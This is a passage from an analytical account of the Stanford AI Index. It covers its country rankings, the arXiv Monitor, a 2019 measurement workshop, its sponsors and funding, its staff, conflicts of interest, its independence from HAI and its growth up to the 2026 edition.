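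The two institutes disagree about how far apart the leaders are. In the Chinese index, the gap narrowed from 22 points for 2023 to 18 for 2025. Stanford's published gap was 30 points for 2023 and 42 for 2024, but its indicators changed, so this isn't a reliable trend. The two indexes use different scales, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and each institute's choices happen to favor its own country. Still, the Chinese institute's staff conceded that China was behind in computing power and highly cited conference papers, and that the gap in venture investment had grown.

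The size of the gap also depends on the measure. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI models' answers, the best US model had 1,503 points in 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). If these points work like chess ratings, voters would prefer the US model about 56% of the time. This lead is far smaller than the one in Stanford's vibrancy scores, which heavily weight the scale of investment and research. On either measure, the evidence since 2019 has made the committee's original claim harder to defend. Fattorini and colleagues themselves gave the US and China a separate section as "the two leading AI nations".

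### The arXiv Monitor

The committee's other new tool in 2019, the arXiv Monitor, did not last as long. Matthew Kenney of Duke University built it to search the full text of papers on arXiv. It sorted papers by the task they addressed, picked out those on ethics and fairness, and identified the authors' institutions and countries. The committee hoped it would give an up-to-date view of technical progress.

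Stanford HAI's *2019 AI Index Report* (2019), the web page for that edition, refers to two tools but describes only the Vibrancy Tool. By November 2026, the AI Index menu on HAI's website listed the Vibrancy Tool but not the Monitor, so the Index has probably dropped it.

### The workshop of October 2019

Kenney discussed the difficulty of this kind of tracking at a workshop that the Index held at HAI on 30 October 2019. He and two other speakers noted that researchers prepare data and train models in such different ways that even results on the same benchmark are hard to compare. More than 150 people from universities, companies, governments and non-profits attended the workshop, which included over 40 presentations.

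In their introduction to the 2019 report, Perrault and colleagues cited the workshop as part of their effort to avoid bias. The workshop took place only weeks before publication, so it can't have had much influence on that year's data. They promised the proceedings "shortly", but the paper, *Measurement in AI Policy* by Mishra, Clark and Perrault, is dated September 2020.

Susan Athey, a Stanford economist, gave the opening talk. Researchers often care about an outcome that is years away, such as the effect of an education programme on people's earnings, so they need short-term measures that predict it. Athey warned that improving the wrong short-term measure can make the long-term outcome worse. The same concern applies to AI rankings, which a country could climb by publishing more papers without getting any better at AI.

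The participants then split into three groups, on research and technical performance, on the economy and policy, and on sustainable development and human rights. From their discussions, Mishra and colleagues identified six problems:

1. **Defining AI.** Counts of papers, jobs and investment all depend on the definition. Susan Woodward of Sand Hill Econometrics asked what counts as an AI company.
2. **Measuring technical progress.** A system can become so closely fitted to one test that its score overstates its ability. Christopher Potts added that comparisons with people often underestimate human performance.
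3. **Using publication data.** Researchers wanted to trace ideas from invention to practical use, and to identify authors' gender and location more reliably.
4. **Measuring economic effects.** Skills, data and management practices are often intangible, and companies take a long time to reorganise around AI, so gains in productivity may appear years after the investment.
5. **Measuring effects on society.** There was little information about who was using AI for social good, or where.
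6. **Measuring the risks of AI in use.** These included faked videos, surveillance and autonomous weapons, for which participants wanted measures that could show when to intervene.

The list is a useful guide to what specialists found difficult, and several items match weaknesses in the 2019 report. For instance, the tool's patent scores depended heavily on one source's coverage. But a workshop can't settle how serious each problem is or how many experts would agree. Mishra and colleagues reported a "consensus" that AI would change the nature of most jobs, which is evidence only of what people in one session thought.

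Members of the Index's steering committee helped organise the workshop, and the speakers included people from Elsevier, PwC and Burning Glass, which had all supplied data for the report. They knew the weaknesses of their figures better than most outsiders would, but the workshop was not an independent review of the Index because they were discussing their own work.

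## Money, staff and independence after the move

PwC, one of the companies that discussed its data at the workshop, also helped fund the Index. The committee and Stanford had listed the Index's sponsors since the first edition, but without the amounts they gave.

### Sponsors

Stanford News named four funders of the first edition: AI100, Google, Microsoft and Toutiao, a Chinese news app from ByteDance. Eric Horvitz and his wife, Mary, had endowed AI100. In the 2018 report, Shoham and colleagues acknowledged "additional startup funds" from Google, Microsoft and ByteDance. These are the same three companies, and startup money sounds like a one-off, so the acknowledgment may refer to their original gifts.

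In a September 2020 paper, Mishra and colleagues thanked six sponsors, of which only Google had been on the earlier lists. The others were McKinsey, PwC, OpenAI, the outsourcing company Genpact and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models. The paper appeared nine months after the 2019 report, so some of the six may not have been sponsors when that report came out.

The same footnote acknowledges HAI's financial support in hosting the October 2019 workshop. This is the clearest evidence that HAI spent its own money on the Index's work.

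### HAI's budget

HAI reportedly aimed to raise more than $1 billion for the whole institute, but that goal doesn't show how much the Index received. HAI's annual income was far smaller. Stanford HAI's *2020 Annual Report* (2021) gives $17.8 million, 84% of it from gifts, and Stanford HAI's *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022) gives $29.7 million. The second figure excludes additions to the endowment, so it doesn't show how close HAI was to its goal.

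Neither annual report has a separate budget line for the Index, but the second has enough detail for a rough estimate of the most it could have cost. HAI called the Index a research programme and spent $6.7 million on research programmes in 2020–21. It also reported $5.7 million in support for its two main types of research grant. If HAI counted those grants as research programmes, about $1.1 million was left for the Index and everything else in the category. The limit could be higher, because HAI may have paid for the Index's staff or publicity under other headings, such as operations or communications.

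HAI's *AI Index* page still invites unrestricted gifts to the institute, "including AI Index", which makes it unclear how much of the money goes to the Index.

### Staff

The first steering committee hired Calvin LeGassick as project manager in 2017. Zoe Bauer had the job for the 2018 edition and was one of its authors. Ian Danforth was technical lead and Michael Chang designed the report.

Saurabh Mishra took over in 2019 as project manager and editor-in-chief. Perrault and colleagues credited Tamara Prstic and Agata Foryciarz with research, Ruth Starkman and Biswas Shrestha with editing, and Kevin Litman-Navarro with data visualisation. Chang again did the design, and Matthew Kenney built the arXiv tool.

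The named team grew from three people to eight, at least four of whom were at Stanford. The acknowledgements don't show how many hours each person worked or who paid them, and some may have made only small contributions.

### Why the 2019 report was so much bigger

HAI's support is an obvious explanation for the report's growth. Excluding the appendix, it went from 68 pages in 2018 to 181 in 2019, the Index's first full year at HAI. The larger team also fits this explanation, but the Index had been a Stanford project since 2017, so having more people at Stanford doesn't prove that HAI was paying them.

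New data contributors explain the added material more directly. The 2018 report thanks about 12 companies and other organisations, apart from universities and conferences, while the 2019 report names 24. Many of the newcomers can be matched to specific additions, such as LinkedIn's hiring figures, PwC's text analysis and Microsoft Academic Graph's counts of papers and patents.

HAI gave a higher total, "more than 35 sponsoring partners and data contributors", in *HAI Institute's latest AI Index Report*, a post on the OECD's AI website. The 24 organisations and six sponsors come to 28 without double counting, so HAI probably also included some of the universities and conferences.

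The larger steering committee is a weaker explanation, because the same nine people signed both reports. But it could have had a delayed effect, since the newest members had a full year to find contributors for the 2019 edition.

These explanations overlap, because a larger staff would have made it much easier to approach the new contributors, agree on definitions and edit the results. HAI's name may also have helped persuade companies to take part. The new contributors probably supplied most of the additional data and the larger team turned it into a report. HAI or the sponsors may have paid for that team.

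### Conflicts of interest

McKinsey and PwC supplied both money and some of the report's most prominent data. The committee also gave special thanks to Monique Tuin of the McKinsey Global Institute for her comments on the report. The overlap between funders and contributors began before the move to HAI. Google was a funder in 2017, and two of its teams provided data for that year's edition.

Three of the six sponsors also had ties to committee members. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI and James Manyika at the McKinsey Global Institute, and the 2019 report lists both employers. Yoav Shoham had co-founded AI21 Labs, but the report lists him only under Stanford. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) corrected this by adding the company next to his name. The omission mattered because Shoham chaired the committee in 2019, even if AI21 Labs became a sponsor only later.

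A sponsor could benefit from the report without changing any of its numbers. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it gains when a Stanford report uses McKinsey's survey as the standard measure of adoption. Companies that build AI gain from a report that emphasises rapid growth, and several mistakes in the 2019 highlights exaggerated growth.

However, careless summarising is a simpler explanation for those mistakes, and there is no evidence that a sponsor asked for any of them. The committee also published material that its sponsors may not have liked, including the low share of companies dealing with fairness and Sam Bowman's criticism of the kind of language systems that Google and OpenAI were building.

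The committee replied that the Index was an independent initiative. Shoham told VentureBeat in December 2019 that the team had set out to be "religious about the quality and objectivity of the data". That is a statement of intent, and the public data and technical appendix are better evidence, although they are less helpful for judging choices a contributor made earlier, such as whom McKinsey surveyed.

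The index also has a practical reason to work with companies, which hold much of the data on hiring, investment and adoption. Without their cooperation, it would have large gaps. This justifies using their data, but it's a weaker argument for taking their money.

### Independence from HAI

In the opening pages of the 2019, 2021 and 2026 reports, the committee calls the Index independent without explaining what this means in practice. It doesn't say there whether HAI's leaders may change the text or who appoints the committee's members.

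HAI has often described the Index as its own. Its 2020–21 annual report refers to "its AI Index", and its *Annual Report 2025* lists the Index among the public resources that HAI "created", which overlooks AI100's role.

HAI managers have also joined the steering committee, so they now help direct the Index. Michael Sellitto, then HAI's deputy director, was a member by 2021. The 2026 committee includes HAI's executive director, Russell Wald, and Vanessa Parli. These appointments are not evidence that HAI has interfered with the findings.

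Paying for the Index through HAI would still link it to industry. In 2020–21, HAI's corporate programme included Google, IBM and Wells Fargo, and $2 million of the institute's income came as cloud-computing credits. The link would be less direct than sponsorship, though, because HAI could pool gifts from many donors before deciding how much to spend on the Index.

### The missing 2020 edition

The committee published no report in 2020. The next one came out on 3 March 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2021 AI Index* (2021), almost 15 months after the 2019 report. The committee called it the fourth edition, so the numbering has no gap. In a footnote to the 2019 highlights, the committee had promised studies on the participation of under-represented minorities "in 2020". The 2021 report has a chapter on diversity.

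Neither the introduction to the 2021 report nor the account of the Index in HAI's annual report explains the gap. The pandemic may have caused it, since HAI's staff were working remotely. But the committee discussed COVID-19 only for its effects on AI, such as higher attendance at conferences that had moved online.

A deliberate change of schedule is at least as plausible. A spring report can cover the whole of the previous year, whereas the December report's start-up funding figures for 2019 stopped on 4 November. The Index has kept to spring since then, including editions in March 2022 and April 2026. As part of a review of its work in 2020, the committee also asked more than 140 readers in government, industry and universities what they found useful. They wanted more on technical performance, diversity and ethics, and comparisons between countries.

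In the 2021 introduction, the committee wrote that it had "deepened our connections" with HAI. Signs of this included Sellitto's membership and HAI's promotion of the report through two public events and five briefings for policymakers and industry leaders. Both staff members, Mishra and Daniel Zhang, were at Stanford.

Despite these closer ties, the next report's main text was five pages shorter than in 2019 and had seven chapters instead of nine, though the committee wrote that it had significantly expanded the data. The vibrancy tool also shrank, to 22 indicators and 26 countries. But the committee was doing more of its own research, including a survey of AI courses at leading universities.

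### Growth up to 2026

HAI did more to publicise the Index the following year. According to Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2023), the institute organised 17 events to promote the 2022 edition, including briefings in Washington and for Canadian members of parliament. A Canadian parliamentary committee then used the Index's data in its report on regulating facial recognition. HAI also said the 2022 edition contained more data that the Index had collected itself than any earlier edition.

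The main text had more than doubled in length by the time of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition.

| Edition | Pages before the appendix | Committee members | Organisations thanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 68 | 9 | About 12 |
| December 2019 | 181 | 9 | 24 |
| March 2021 | 176 | 11 | 21 |
| April 2026 | 384 | 18 | 7 |

The last column doesn't count the same thing each year. The 2018 count leaves out universities and conferences, and the 2026 count covers only the seven organisations that the committee thanked for data. It thanked other contributors individually, chapter by chapter. Even so, the 2026 report grew without a longer list of outside organisations, so the Index's own staff are a more likely cause of growth than in 2019.

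Sha Sajadieh led the 2026 edition, with Loredana Fattorini as research manager and five other researchers. Six of the seven were at Stanford. The research funder Schmidt Sciences collaborated on the science chapter.

The sponsors had changed again by then. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary by an outside website, lists Google, OpenAI, the data company Quid, the US National Science Foundation and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as continuing from 2025, with the technology company Infosys as a new sponsor. The list may be unreliable because the summary contains other mistakes, such as naming only three of the committee's six new members and assigning Schmidt Sciences to the medicine chapter.

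If the list is right, the Index had become less dependent on companies, since all six sponsors on the 2020 list were businesses. McKinsey still provided data but was no longer a sponsor. Quid both provided data and sponsored the Index.

John Etchemendy had left the committee, as Stanford HAI announced when it named the new members. Toby Walsh, one of the outside experts from the 2018 report, and Russ Altman of AI100 had joined. Five of the 18 members had a company listed as an employer or affiliation: Clark at Anthropic, Manyika at Google, Shoham at AI21 Labs, Juan Carlos Niebles at Salesforce and Terah Lyons at JPMorgan Chase. The proportion had fallen slightly since 2019, when three of the nine members had company ties, counting Shoham's undisclosed one.

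In the 2026 introduction, the Index's team argued that neutral measurement matters because much of the data on AI comes from organisations "with a stake in the technology's success". The same concern applies to some of the team's own findings. One of the report's main takeaways was that Anthropic's best model led its Chinese rivals by 2.7%, and Clark co-founded Anthropic. The conflict is probably harmless here, because the report lists his employer and the percentage matches the gap in Arena's public voting.
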